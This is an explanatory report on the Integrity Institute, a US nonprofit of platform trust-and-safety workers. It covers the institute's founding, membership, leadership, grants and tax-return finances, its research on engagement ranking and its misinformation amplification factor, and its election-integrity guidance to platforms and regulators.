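# The Integrity Institute: its members, funding, research and policy advice

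## Who belongs to the institute, who runs it and who pays for it

The Integrity Institute is a US nonprofit professional association for people who have worked on safety inside technology companies. It is also a think tank that draws on its members for reports, guidance and briefings. Sahar Massachi and Jeff Allen, two former Facebook employees, launched it in October 2021, and it had more than 600 members by 2026. It focuses on the "social internet", which means mainly social media but also games, dating apps, marketplaces and other products where users meet each other. It advises legislators and regulators in several countries. Foundations have provided most of its money.

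### What integrity workers do

Integrity workers are the people inside a technology company who try to stop others from misusing its product. They deal with hate speech, harassment, hoaxes, scams and fake accounts, on teams with names such as anti-abuse, anti-spam, responsible innovation, and trust and safety. The definition on the Integrity Institute's *Membership* page also covers the structures that govern what people see and who can contact them, and it includes raising the quality of what circulates as well as reducing harm. For example, where a moderator might delete a scam message once someone reports it, an integrity engineer would ask why one person could open a thousand accounts and message strangers from all of them, and would try to change that.

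In *A note from our Founders*, Allen and Massachi compared integrity work to city planning. Like planners who put in speed bumps and lay out sewers, integrity workers design a platform so that it doesn't depend on someone stepping in by hand each time there is a problem.

In the Berkman Klein Center interview *All Tech Is Human Library Podcast Series #15*, Massachi explained why he avoided "trust and safety", the more common name for the field. The term made him think of content moderation and policy staff, but he wanted to stress design and product. He also wondered whether platforms had earned any trust yet. "Integrity" suggested structural integrity to him, and so a system under abuse, with behaviour and actors to study as well as content.

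Massachi also made a free-speech argument for integrity work in *Applying Industry Integrity Experience to Tech Reform* (2023), an interview with the Institute for Data, Democracy and Politics at George Washington University. He said integrity teams argue day to day about how much weight to give a retweet or how to make spamming harder, which spares them many fights over the merits of particular posts. That seems right, but Massachi has also proposed feeds that optimise for quality, which require somebody to decide what quality is.

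The institute has never used the word "integrity" strictly. It admits people from trust and safety teams, and its *Research* page now describes its members as trust and safety professionals.

### From Facebook to a public launch

Massachi worked at Facebook from 2016 to 2019, first on the Civic Engagement team, which helped people register to vote, and then on its successor, Civic Integrity. According to *A Kinder, Gentler Web*, a profile in Brandeis University's alumni magazine, Civic Integrity was partly a response to Russian interference in the 2016 US election. Its first aim was to keep foreign and domestic actors from using Facebook to harm elections, and it later took on other abuses across the company's products. Allen was a data scientist at Facebook in the same years and worked on the incentives that Facebook and Instagram created for publishers.

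Massachi was proud of the work but frustrated by its standing in the company. He told the journalist Issie Lapowsky that integrity staff had to "jump through a lot more hoops than normal product work". The P2P Foundation's wiki entry *Integrity Institute* quotes at length from Lapowsky's report on the institute's launch for the news site Protocol. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, released internal documents that supported his complaint by showing how often senior people had disregarded the Civic Integrity team's recommendations.

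Work on the institute began before Haugen's disclosures. Massachi and Allen started discussing an independent organisation in January 2021, and by February nine people were meeting by video call, according to the founders' account in *Launching*, a later institute newsletter. The group worked out its mission at a retreat in July. The institute launched publicly in October, when the disclosures had legislators and reporters asking how Facebook worked inside, and the founders were keen to use that interest.

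They also distanced themselves from Haugen's method by not calling themselves whistleblowers and by promising to keep the non-disclosure agreements (NDAs) they had signed with former employers. Massachi recruited with a memo on what was wrong with social media and how he would fix it. When people told him they agreed with most of it and disliked the rest, he invited them to disagree in public.

Lapowsky counted 11 members from nine platforms at launch, whereas the founders' letter refers to "dozens". The founders may have counted people who were taking part but hadn't formally joined.

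The institute began as a project of Community Partners, a California charity that acted as its fiscal sponsor, holding its money and providing its tax-exempt status. That arrangement ended on 1 March 2023, and the institute has been independent since. Its tax filings are under its legal name, Tech Integrity Institute. Charity Navigator's *Tech Integrity Institute*, an entry in a directory of US charities, also uses that name.

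The founders incorporated the institute in September 2021 according to the Brandeis profile, but in March 2023 according to the institute's tax returns. They may have registered something in 2021 that stayed mostly idle while Community Partners held the money. There is a little evidence for this. One board member finished a three-year term in 2024, so some kind of board must have existed by 2021. But no earlier company appears in the returns, and the question remains open.

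### How members' experience becomes public work

To join, a person needs about six months of integrity work at a platform, at any point in their career. Consulting for platforms is not enough. Members join as individuals, so a TikTok employee does not represent TikTok. Membership is free, and members agree to an oath, a code of conduct and a confidentiality policy.

Much of what membership offers is social, including a Slack workspace, meetups, job leads and advice from people who have had the same problem. The founders described the institute as a neighbourhood café with a workshop attached, and a member who never takes part in the projects still counts as a good member. Those who do take part usually join a working group, where members discuss an issue, propose topics for the institute to address and start projects, according to the Integrity Institute's *At a Glance* page. Staff help turn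 the results into briefings, guides and responses to governments.

Fellows take on larger projects. Visiting fellows are volunteers who each lead or share a project for six months, with a staff sponsor and their expenses covered. The Integrity Institute's *Former Resident Fellows* page lists 16 visiting fellows who started in July 2023. Several held platform jobs at the time, including the head of Discord's platform policy team and the lead of Nextdoor's moderation product. Resident fellows work full-time on a salary for three to twelve months. The resident scheme began in late 2023, after a year of layoffs in the industry. The institute credits its fellows with 20 reports and briefings in 2024, some written for other organisations.

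To protect confidentiality, the Integrity Institute tells its people to avoid any non-public technical information, unreleased or rejected products, and details of how a platform works that the company has not made public. Its rule of thumb is that anything a competitor would find useful is probably confidential. Members may share general opinions and discuss integrity concepts. Under its *Code of Conduct*, meetings normally follow the Chatham House rule, so members may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it.

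The rules protect members from lawsuits, and without them few current employees could take part. But they also limit what readers can check. A member may know from an internal experiment that a design change cut harassment by a third, and may recommend the change, but cannot publish the experiment. Readers therefore have to trust work based on members' experience in a way they don't have to trust the institute's research on public data. Agreement among thirty practitioners from rival companies is evidence, but outsiders cannot check it as they could a dataset.

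Members do not always agree. *Announcing*, the institute's post introducing its first resident fellows, included a "hot take" from most of them. Matt Motyl, a former Meta researcher, thought that ranking posts by engagement (clicks, likes, comments and so on) usually does harm when the subject is health, news or politics. Tom Cunningham, an economist who had worked at Facebook and Twitter, put most of the blame on resharing and forwarding, and explicitly not on ranking by engagement. The institute's code of conduct requires members who mention their affiliation in public to make clear that they speak for themselves.

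Membership has grown quickly. The Integrity Institute had more than 80 members from over 20 platforms at the time of its early funding announcements. It had more than 210 by June 2023, more than 350 by the launch of the resident fellowships, and about 400 by February 2024. In 2026 it has over 600, from more than 80 companies and 23 countries. Layoffs probably helped, since people who had lost their jobs and colleagues had a good reason to join.

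Members keep their membership even if they leave the field, so these totals can hardly fall and do not measure how many people are active. Participation in particular projects is a better guide. According to the Integrity Institute, more than 30 members contributed to the guidance on protecting elections and 20 to a briefing on transparency. In 2024, 45 experts gave feedback on nine proposed regulations. These numbers are respectable for expert work but much smaller than 600.

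### Leadership

After the institute became independent, its two founders at first held most of the formal power. The 2023 tax return, on the nonprofit data site Siviq, lists a board of three. Massachi, the executive director, was chair; Allen, the chief research officer, was treasurer and secretary; and Paul Gowder was the only independent member.

That changed in 2024. Samidh Chakrabarti replaced Massachi as board president in May, according to the next year's return, also on Siviq, and the Integrity Institute's *Get To Know Our New Interim ED and New Board Members* gives the same month for the vote. Massachi also left the executive director's job that year, though not necessarily in May. In *A big announcement*, he said he was leaving because he wanted a rest after three years of start-up life, and because he wanted to support US democracy and elections in ways outside the institute's methods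 and positioning. "We're not advocates; we are scientists," he wrote of the institute. He stayed on as a member.

In *Important news from Integrity Institute*, Allen announced a temporary team of three: himself for research, Rachel Townsend for operations and David Jay for the community. Karin Sabey, who had led other nonprofits through similar transitions, then became interim executive director. The board also added three outsiders: Megan Stifel of the Institute for Security and Technology, Meetali Jain of the Tech Justice Law Project, and Wafa Ben-Hassine of Omidyar Network, one of the institute's funders. The 2024 return lists five of six voting members as independent, a much healthier ratio than one in three.

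Alba Cruz-Hacker now runs the institute as chief executive. Her first message to the community, the Integrity Institute's *A Message From Our New CEO* (2025), appeared on 4 November. She has a background in running nonprofit, corporate and government organisations, and is the first permanent head not to come from a platform integrity team. Allen still leads research. The Integrity Institute's *About Us* page lists three other staff and a board of four: Stifel, the finance specialist Vic Madan, and two people with long platform careers, Vaishnavi J and Theodora Skeadas. The 2024 tax return lists 14 employees, but that figure includes everyone on the payroll at any time in the year, so comparing it with the current five gives only a rough sign that the team has shrunk.

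### Grants and accounts

The institute began with volunteers and the founders' own money. The first outside money on record was a $50,000 Roddenberry Fellowship awarded to Massachi personally, which he used to help fund the organisation. Foundations later funded it too.

| Funder | Amount | Date | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roddenberry Fellowship, to Massachi | $50,000 | October 2021 | Fellowship for 2022; helped fund the institute |
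| Knight Foundation, Omidyar Network, Craig Newmark Philanthropies, Avaaz, and Debra Fine and Martin Schneider | Over $1 million in all | After the October 2021 launch | Building the community and sharing its knowledge |
| Knight Foundation | $520,000 over three years | Before the 2022 US midterms | Elections Integrity Program |
| Hewlett Foundation | $1 million | 4 May 2023 | General operations for 12 months, including a new fellowship programme |
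| Packard Foundation, MacArthur Foundation, Public Interest Technology Infrastructure Fund | Not stated | By the launch of the resident fellowships | General operations |

Adding up the rows could count money twice, because Knight's $520,000 election grant may well be part of the Integrity Institute's first million. The institute named Knight among the donors of that million, and it gave the same membership figure then as when it announced the election grant. The date and term of the Hewlett grant come from the Hewlett Foundation's own record, *Integrity Institute*.

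The institute has separate accounts only from March 2023. Before then, its finances were part of the consolidated figures published by Community Partners, which does not audit its individual projects, so outsiders cannot trace how the institute spent its first money. For later spending, its annual US nonprofit tax returns (Form 990) give a fairly full picture.

| | March–December 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
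| Revenue | $3,029,402 | $1,038,058 |
| – contributions and grants | $3,029,402 | $966,847 |
| – service fees | $0 | $71,211 |
| Spending | $1,084,025 | $1,632,871 |
| Surplus or deficit | $1,945,377 | –$594,813 |
| Net assets at year end | $1,945,377 | $1,350,564 |
| – with donor restrictions | $1,016,577 | $798,045 |

Revenue fell by two thirds and spending rose by half, but both changes are smaller than they look. The first column covers only about ten months, and monthly spending rose by roughly a quarter.

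The fall in revenue partly reflects how the institute records grants. It uses accrual accounting, under which a nonprofit generally records a grant when the donor promises it unconditionally, even if the money is for later years. If a foundation promises $600,000 over three years, the whole sum counts as revenue in the first year and nothing counts in the next two, even if the work continues at the same pace. The Hewlett grant is probably a milder example. If it came without conditions, all $1 million counts as 2023 revenue, although about a third of its twelve months fell in 2024. Moving that third to 2024 would reduce the drop in revenue from 66% to about half. Any balance that Community Partners transferred in March 2023 would also have raised that year's revenue, though the return has no separate line for it.

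This explains some of the fall, but not most of it. Donors still owed the institute only $335,000 at the end of 2023, so about $2.7 million of that year's revenue had already arrived as cash. About $1 million arrived in 2024. Donors may have paid early for later work, which would make 2023 revenue unusually high, but the institute spent more than it took in during 2024, and its cash fell from $1,650,671 to $995,498. Its fundraising costs more than doubled that year, to $200,039.

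The institute's net assets of $1,350,564 would cover about ten months of spending at the 2024 rate, but donors had restricted $798,045 of that to particular purposes or periods. The remaining $552,519 would last about four months. In practice, the reserves would last somewhere between four and ten months, because restricted money can still pay for the projects it was given for, including staff pay and benefits, which made up 69% of the institute's total costs in 2024.

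The money also comes from few donors, so losing one or two foundations would hurt the institute badly. To qualify as a publicly supported charity, a nonprofit has to add up whatever each donor gives beyond 2% of its total support, which is about $80,000 for the institute. Across the two returns, that excess came to $2,751,653 of the $3,996,249 in contributions, or 69%.

It is unclear whether there was a recovery in 2025. As of June 2026, Siviq listed no tax return for that year under the institute's legal name or tax number, but the return may not have been due yet, because a nonprofit with a calendar-year budget can extend its deadline to mid-November.

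### Independence from technology companies

The Integrity Institute says on its *Our Finances* page that its donors enable it to "remain independent from tech corporate funding". The claim matters because the institute judges the products of the companies that trained its members, and readers would see its judgments differently if those companies paid for them.

The claim is accurate for the institute's known grants, since none of the named donors is a technology company. Some of the donors' fortunes come from the industry (Omidyar founded eBay, Newmark founded Craigslist, and the founders of Hewlett-Packard set up the Hewlett and Packard foundations), but a founder's foundation is not a company whose product is under review. The full donor list is not public, as is normal for US nonprofits.

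The institute reported no service fees in 2023. In 2024 it earned $71,211 from them, about 7% of its revenue, but its tax return does not identify who paid or for what. The clients could have been universities, regulators, charities or platforms. If any were platforms, fees of that size would hardly have given them control over the institute, but it would no longer have been literally "independent from tech corporate funding".

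Whether platforms pay the Integrity Institute has become a more pressing question now that it offers commissioned research and consulting. It lists corporate teams first among its possible partners, ahead of regulators and civil society organisations, and it also hires out speakers for internal gatherings. After Cruz-Hacker's arrival it began to seek sponsors as well, in an announcement that neither invites technology companies by name nor excludes them. Selling expertise is sensible to try for an organisation with perhaps four months of free reserves and a handful of large donors, and platforms are the most likely buyers. Nothing public shows that a platform has bought anything, but a list of clients and the amounts they paid would settle the question.

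Companies could also influence the institute through its members' ties to them, not only through money. Many members work for platforms now or hope to again, and the institute reminds them in its confidentiality policy that current employees generally may not disparage their employers. Among current board members, Skeadas works on trust and safety policy at DoorDash, and Vaishnavi J runs a firm that advises platforms on child safety. The institute asks board members to sign a conflict-of-interest policy at least once a year. Its expertise comes from these ties, so it could not cut them without becoming a different organisation.

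## How platform design spreads harm, and what the institute would change

The Integrity Institute argues that harmful posts spread on social media partly because of how companies design their feeds. If a company ranks posts by how likely people are to react to them, harmful posts tend to reach more people than harmless ones, even when nobody at the company wants that. The institute therefore prioritizes changing ranking and other features over removing harmful posts one at a time.

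### How a feed comes to reward harm

A feed always has more posts available than a user will read, so software has to choose. Dean Eckles, an MIT professor and former Facebook scientist, explained the usual method to US senators in December 2021, and his testimony is in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Disrupting Dangerous Algorithms* (2023). For each post, the platform estimates the probability that this particular user will like it, comment on it, hide it and so on. It gives each action a weight and adds up the results:

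score = weight(like) × P(like) + weight(comment) × P(comment) + … + weight(hide) × P(hide)

The posts with the highest scores go to the top of the feed. Hiding a post normally has a negative weight. Ranking is engagement-based when most of the weight is on likes, comments, shares and viewing time.

Harmful posts can attract more engagement. *Ranked Feeds and the Harms They Pose* (Massachi, 2022) bases this point on a 2018 note by Mark Zuckerberg, who wrote that wherever Facebook drew the line for what it allowed, people engaged more with posts that came close to it, "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content". A model trained on past engagement will score such posts highly, so more people see them. Their reactions then feed into the next predictions, and a user who lingers on borderline posts gets more of them. Creators notice what does well and make more of it.

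Outside evidence supports parts of this. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) cites research in which each extra moral-emotional word in a tweet was associated with a 12% higher chance of sharing. In another study, Facebook and Twitter users shared posts about the opposing political side about twice as often as posts about their own. As for creators, Allen found in 2019, while at Facebook, that people in Kosovo and Macedonia ran many of the most popular US pages and groups for African Americans, Christians and Native Americans. They mainly reposted copied material that had already drawn high engagement.

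Massachi concluded that platforms can't fix this by banning one kind of bad behaviour after another. He called this the "gravity well" problem. A ban leaves the reward for engagement in place, so people keep looking for ways round the ban, and a stricter ban increases the reward for whoever succeeds. Employees have the same incentive, and a team responsible for raising engagement may undo a colleague's safety fix without noticing. Massachi wanted companies to change the top-level goals they use to judge products and staff.

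Removal also tends to come late. In *Misinformation Amplification Analysis and Tracking Dashboard*, Allen cited studies suggesting that a false post typically gets 90% of its engagement in less than a day, usually before any fact check appears. He still wanted fact-checking, which helps stop known falsehoods from going viral again.

Clickbait, spam and scams engage people but put them off the platform over time, so a company has a selfish reason to demote them. But institute fellow Tom Cunningham writes in *Ranking by Engagement* that nudity, hate speech and partisan speech often engage people and also keep them coming back, and that users asked about such posts are often fairly positive. A company that pursued long-term loyalty instead of clicks would get rid of the clickbait but might well keep the hate speech. Removing the hate speech too would take a goal other than keeping users, or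 outside pressure.

### The misinformation amplification dashboard

In October 2022, with a grant from the Knight Foundation, the institute launched a public dashboard to measure how much extra engagement false posts get. Allen's team collected fact checks by members of the International Fact-Checking Network, extracted the links to social media posts and recorded the engagement on each post. For every false post they calculated a misinformation amplification factor (MAF):

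MAF = engagement on the false post ÷ average engagement on the same creator's earlier posts

The baseline covers the creator's posts from the previous two weeks, or the previous 15 posts if there were few in that period. Allen then averaged the logarithms of the factors for each platform, because a few extremely popular posts would dominate an ordinary average.

In an invented example, a creator's posts average 200 interactions over two weeks, and then a false one gets 1,000, which makes its MAF 5. A second creator averages 50 and gets 4,000 for a false post, a MAF of 80. The platform's figure would be 20, which comes from averaging the logarithms of 5 and 80 and converting the result back. The ordinary average would be 42.5.

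The September 2022 sample contained almost 600 posts, according to MediaPost's *TikTok And Twitter Amplify Most Misinformation, Report Finds*. Most of the fact-checked posts came from Facebook and Twitter. Allen's *Misinformation Amplification Analysis in the US Midterm Elections*, from shortly before the November midterms, gave separate figures for false claims about voting and election fraud. In *Big Tech, Little Action* (2023), the campaign group Avaaz, one of the institute's early donors, applied the measure to 108 posts about a single anti-vaccine film. The institute helped with the method and processed the data, so this was not an independent check.

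| Platform | Engagement counted at launch | All topics, at launch in October 2022 (90% interval) | Election claims, before the November 2022 midterms (90% interval) | Avaaz, one film, February 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | Likes, replies, retweets | 35 (25–51) | 6.6 (3.0–14) | 17 |
| TikTok | Views | 29 (9.5–91) | – | 31 |
| YouTube | Views | 6.1 (3.3–12) | – | 6 |
| Facebook | Reactions, comments, shares | 4.2 (3.5–5.0) | 3.0 (1.6–5.6) | Not significant |
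| Instagram | Likes, comments | 2.9 (2.4–3.5) | 2.0 (1.3–3.0) | 3 |

Allen attributed the differences to platform design. Twitter users could retweet with a tap and a confirmation, and TikTok recommended public videos to people who didn't follow the creator, whereas Instagram offered few ways to share a post. He also ruled out the possibility that the gap between Facebook and Twitter came from different false claims circulating on each, because it hardly changed when he kept only claims that had appeared on both.

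The bigger weakness is how the posts got into the sample. Fact-checkers are more likely to notice a post that is already doing well. Suppose they only notice posts with at least 1,000 interactions. Then every false post in the sample by the first creator in the example will have a MAF of 5 or more, but so would that creator's true posts if they were selected the same way. A platform where all posts have very uneven reach, as on TikTok, could therefore score high even if it treated true and false posts alike. Allen acknowledged the selection problem. It helps that he checked that his findings held for copies of a claim that fact-checkers had gone looking for. He also described the MAF as what to expect from a "well crafted lie", not from every false post. The natural control would be a MAF for posts that fact-checkers examined and found accurate. Allen's team labelled such posts too, but the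 published averages cover only the false ones.

Some biases lower the factor instead. A few hits raise a creator's average, so a typical post falls below it and would have a factor under 1. And when a platform deletes an account, Allen can't compute a baseline for it. He suspected this was one reason for Twitter's much lower election figure, since some of the most popular false election posts came from accounts Twitter had deleted.

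The MAF cannot separate the effect of ranking from users' own sharing. It counts the total engagement a post received, whether people found it through a recommendation or because a friend passed it on. Allen meant it to cover both, since a retweet button is also a design choice, but a company cannot use it to work out which feature to change. The best clue is that Facebook videos, which depended heavily on recommendations, had a MAF of 14, compared with 4.2 for Facebook overall. But this comparison is still between different kinds of post. To isolate the effect of ranking, somebody would have to change it for a random group of users while keeping the share button the same.

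### Ranking by something other than engagement

If engagement is a poor guide, platforms need another way to rank content. Allen tried PageRank, Google's original method of scoring a page by the links that point to it. Sources of misinformation rarely scored above 1.25, while the sources that fact-checkers relied on regularly scored above 1.5. The test was fairly easy, because fact-checkers tend to use established organisations that many pages link to. PageRank also did little to identify false posts by politicians, and several candidates with high scores published them as the midterms approached.

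The institute got much closer to company practice through a daylong workshop with Pinterest, UC Berkeley and others. The 18 participants, mostly from seven large platforms, went through 20 propositions about ranking, and Cunningham and colleagues published the conclusions with whatever public evidence they could find. They discussed several kinds of non-engagement signal:

- **Quality scores**, which rate a post in the same way for every viewer, for example as spam or as informative.
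- **Item-level surveys**, which ask a sample of users about a particular post, for example whether it was worth their time.
- **User controls**, such as "see less like this" or blocking an account.
- **Diverse engagement**, meaning approval from people who usually disagree. Ranking by it is often called bridging.

Companies care a great deal about retention, or whether users keep coming back, and engagement-based ranking improves it. Cunningham and colleagues report that when platforms moved users to roughly chronological feeds, those users spent less time there and returned less often. In 2020 experiments, time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram.

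Adding quality scores to the engagement predictions seems to improve retention further, though it takes a while. When YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and was rising. Facebook did roughly the reverse, removing many of the quality scores from the ranking for a random group of users. After a month the group saw about 0.4% more posts, but after two years it was less active than everyone else. Companies typically test a new feature for only one or two weeks before deciding whether to launch it, so they could easily reject a change like YouTube's.

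The largest effects in the Facebook experiment came from clickbait and pages stuffed with adverts, which Cunningham would expect to drive users away. Hate speech may not have the same effect, so these results don't show that every kind of quality improvement helps a platform keep its users.

The evidence on surveys is more mixed. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook ranked political posts partly by whether users would call them "worth your time", and views of misinformation fell by 12%. Several platforms told the workshop that at least one of their survey models was associated with better retention, but Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence of this. One platform's predictions of survey answers had a correlation of only about 0.2 with the answers users gave. Surveys also don't settle who decides what quality is, because wording matters and a company can try out questions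 until it finds an innocuous one that justifies demoting what it already wanted to demote.

On most platforms only a few percent of users use the controls, but their complaints are useful. In 2022 Facebook used clicks on the small "X" beside a post to predict what other people would dislike. The prevalence of "viral inflammatory content" fell by 8–10%, and more users said the posts they saw were worth their time.

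### Choosing a remedy for a particular risk

Better ranking helps only with harms that spread through a ranked feed, so it doesn't prevent threats sent by private message. For the wider range of harms, the Integrity Institute recommends that regulators and platforms assess the scale, cause and nature of each risk, and use the findings to choose and justify the remedy.

In an invented case, adults send unwanted messages to teenagers. The scale is how many teenagers receive them and how often. The nature of the risk is what the messages contain and how badly they could hurt someone, which affects how far a fix can justifiably inconvenience other users. The cause matters most for choosing the fix. If the platform's friend suggestions introduce most of these adults, it should stop suggesting teenagers to them. If the adults find teenagers through public follower lists, the platform should hide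 the lists, because changing the suggestions will achieve little.

Massachi's slides listed data that such an assessment could use, including prevalence and concentration. Prevalence is the share of all views that fall on violating content. Concentration is how many users see one, two, three or more such posts in a given period. A platform needs both, because the same prevalence could mean a little exposure for everybody or a lot for a few vulnerable people. To trace causes, he also wanted to know where in the app a user saw the post and whether the platform had recommended the account that posted it.

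Companies publish little of this. The institute's Global Transparency Audit evaluates how transparent platforms are, including in the reports they file under the Digital Services Act, the EU law that makes large platforms assess and reduce systemic risks, and recommends ways to make those reports more meaningful. In 2022 Massachi asked for four kinds of disclosure: overall metrics, samples of content, an account of how ranking works and an account of company processes. The samples would be especially valuable because, if platforms regularly released thousands of randomly chosen views of public posts, researchers could estimate how much of what people see is false without depending on what fact-checkers happen to notice.

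*Prevention by Design*, written with the Council on Technology and Social Cohesion, applies the institute's preference for design over moderation to gender-based violence enabled by technology. The paper argues that moderation acts only after the harm is done and leaves victims responsible for their own safety, and it calls on platforms to build safety and user control into their products from the start.

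### Eckles's objection and later experiments

Eckles thought it plausible that ranking causes harm in particular cases. But he told the senators that "we lack clear evidence about broader aggregate harms or benefits of algorithmic ranking". He also said that established platforms don't simply maximise short-term engagement, since they already use surveys and negative signals.

He was cautious mainly because people adapt. Suppose a relative posts a lot about politics you dislike and a lot about fishing. The algorithm shows you mostly the fishing posts, which looks like a filter bubble. But a chronological feed might show you so much of the politics that you unfollow the relative, and then you would see even less from the other side. Politicians and publishers would adapt too, so comparing what two rankings show today is a poor guide to what would happen if everyone had the second one. Eckles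 added that rumours on WhatsApp, which had no ranking algorithm, had led to lynchings in India.

He warned against chronological feeds in particular. In a leaked Facebook test, users given a chronological feed saw far more spam and other likely bad content, and they hid many more posts. Simple rankings are also easier to manipulate.

The institute largely agrees about chronological feeds. *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), which Allen co-wrote, argues that there are many better alternatives. A follow-up, the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Bringing Better Feeds to Life*, lists more harmful content and more spammy posting among the possible drawbacks of chronological feeds. It recommends quality and bridging signals, and experiments lasting a year or more, which most platforms don't run. The Integrity Institute has also made some concessions on overall harm. Its website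 features an analysis in which Cunningham concluded that social media has probably not made a huge contribution to US polarisation.

Experiments since 2021 have supported Eckles on chronological feeds. According to *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), a study of the 2020 US election, users with chronological feeds saw more untrustworthy content on both Facebook and Instagram, though less uncivil content on Facebook. Cunningham and colleagues put the increase in untrustworthy content at 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. But Facebook's normal ranking included quality signals, and Courthouse News reported that the company had also changed its algorithm during the study period, with what it called emergency measures. The study therefore provides little support for ranking by engagement alone.

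Evidence that ranking can change political views came from X. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 experiment that randomly assigned users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks. Users who switched to the algorithmic feed engaged more and moved towards more conservative opinions, but switching the algorithm off had little effect. Nature Asia reported that people on the algorithmic feed were more likely to follow conservative activists. This could explain why the two switches had different effects, because users keep the accounts they have followed. Eckles described this kind of adaptation, and it means earlier experiments that only switched an algorithm off could have missed its effects. The X experiment also weakens his claim that evidence was lacking, at least for one platform at one time.

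*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of the institute's proposals. The researchers used a browser extension to change what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, X and Reddit for up to six months around the 2024 US election. Some users got a feed that favoured bridging posts, and others got one with added news from credible sources. Across all five alternative feeds, the gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and the other one shrank by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. That gap has grown by about 0.6 points a year over recent decades, so the effect is worth having. On the full polarisation index, however, it was only 0.03 standard deviations. The researchers found no effect on well-being or news knowledge, and users reported slightly worse experiences.

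Daily use rose by about 19 seconds on X but fell by 22 seconds on Facebook and 12 on Reddit. The decreases are small, though a company with billions of users would notice them. Stray and colleagues expect a larger reduction in polarisation if a platform adopted such a ranking for everyone, partly because creators would then have a reason to post differently. A browser extension used by a few thousand people can't test that, so the experiment doesn't show whether creators learn what the feed rewards, which is the last step of the institute's argument.

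## Election reports and advice to legislators and regulators

Elections are a hard test of the institute's preference for changing platform design over moderating content, because a false claim about where or how to vote can do damage within a few hours. The institute has advised technology companies on elections since 2022, and in 2024 the European Commission cited that advice in its guidance for the largest platforms. The institute has also briefed US Senate staff on child safety and responded to consultations in the EU and the UK. There is good evidence that the institute influenced the Commission's text, but much less evidence that it has changed any US bill.

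### The Elections Integrity Program

Katie Harbath led the Elections Integrity Program when it launched before the 2022 US midterms. As a director of public policy at Facebook, she had built the global teams that worked on elections and helped politicians use the network. The Integrity Institute planned to run the programme through 2024 to help small companies plan for elections, hold large ones to account, and give the public and policymakers tools for understanding online propaganda.

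Besides the misinformation amplification dashboard, the programme worked with the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, to produce a database of technology companies' announcements about elections. According to the Integrity Institute's *Elections Integrity Program* page, the database covers nearly 50 companies and 20 years. A journalist can use it to check whether a company that promised a voting information page for one election promised one for the next. The database can't show whether the company kept its promise, and it may miss safeguards that were dropped, because companies are keener to announce new safeguards than the closure of old ones.

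In 2024 the institute released a voter survey with the Bipartisan Policy Center and the States United Democracy Center, a US group that works on election protection. Americans learned about elections mainly through television and social media, and the three organisations concluded that authoritative sources may struggle to reach voters. This is a problem for platforms because one of their most common election measures is a link to official voting information.

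On 14 November 2025, the Integrity Institute published *Mapping Foreign Influence Operations Across U.S. Online Spaces*, a report by its elections fellow, Nicholas Shen, on foreign influence operations online during the 2020 and 2024 US presidential elections. Such research can cover only operations that someone has exposed, so if more come to light in one election than in another, foreign governments may have been more active or investigators may have looked harder.

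### What the guides tell companies to do

The Integrity Institute wrote its first election guide, *Elections integrity best practices* (2023), mainly for newer and smaller companies. The guide argues that no platform can stay out of politics, because users will talk about it anyway. A company that bans political content must first define "political", and any definition will favour some groups over others, often those already in power. A ban on political adverts also blocks campaigns that encourage people to vote, and it can stop outside groups from answering a lie late in the race.

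**Before the vote**, a company has to decide which elections need the most attention. The institute expected 65 elections in 54 countries in 2024, more than most companies could staff properly. It suggests a single risk score for each country that combines:

- the date and type of the election
- the company's own data, such as engagement with political posts
- outside datasets on the country's politics
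- the company's legal and reputational risks

The weights depend on how many users the platform has in a country, how much political discussion it hosts there and how likely violence is. People who know the country then adjust the ranking by hand.

Suppose a platform has 20 million users in a stable democracy and 2 million in a country where the last election ended in riots. If it ranks countries by users alone, the first country gets the staff. If it multiplies users by a severity rating of 1 for the first country and 15 for the second, the scores are 20 and 30, and the second country ranks higher. The result depends on the severity ratings, which is one reason to have local experts check them.

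The institute adapts its staffing advice to the size of the company. A start-up should make one person responsible for elections, even if it isn't their whole job. A medium-sized company might borrow a product team for an important vote. The institute thinks a company with enough presence in a country to affect its election can afford to pay people to work on the problem there. Such a company should also get to know local civil society groups at least a year before the election, because those groups will be busy close to the vote.

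The institute recommends that companies then rehearse with red teams, groups that look for ways a plan could fail, with perhaps 40% of the members coming from outside the product team. Its scenarios include a doctored news video that announces a winner too early, a politician's hacked account, and a post that keeps circulating as a screenshot after the platform removes the original.

During the election, speed matters most. The institute says a platform should be able to decide within an hour what to do about a presidential candidate's new post. To do that, the platform must already have settled who decides, how a case reaches that person and who writes down the reasons.

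A company needs a separate process for detecting and acting on false voting instructions, such as the institute's example of a claim that voters must use a blue pen. Such claims tend to spread while polls are open or just before, so adding reviewers to the normal queue won't help enough.

The institute also recommends preparing temporary "break glass" measures for extreme situations. Around elections, companies make changes such as reviewing posts after fewer user reports and slowing the spread of everything on the platform. A company should also handle governments' formal legal demands separately from their informal suggestions, and keep a record of its dealings with them. Without that record, it would struggle to answer a later accusation that officials had secretly told it what to remove.

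Many companies have users in countries where none of their staff speak the language. The institute acknowledges that every option in these countries has serious drawbacks. Automated translation loses context, and outside contractors may be biased where language and political divisions coincide. Organised groups can abuse simple systems that rely on user reports by reporting en masse. A company can also limit the reach of new accounts or slow down sharing, which takes much less knowledge of the language. That is probably the best practical argument for the institute's design approach, because the approach can be applied where moderation is weakest.

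After the vote, the company has to decide when the election is over, which is difficult if the loser disputes the result. It should then end each temporary measure or make it permanent, and hold a review.

Measuring success is harder. The institute warns that monthly comparisons mean little when political attention rises and falls, and that counts of interventions measure effort rather than results. Removals may double because there was twice as much abuse or because the company became twice as good at finding it. A second guide covered goals and metrics, along with product design and work with outside parties, according to the institute's *New Guide Provides Concrete Elections Integrity Recommendations for Online Platforms* (2023).

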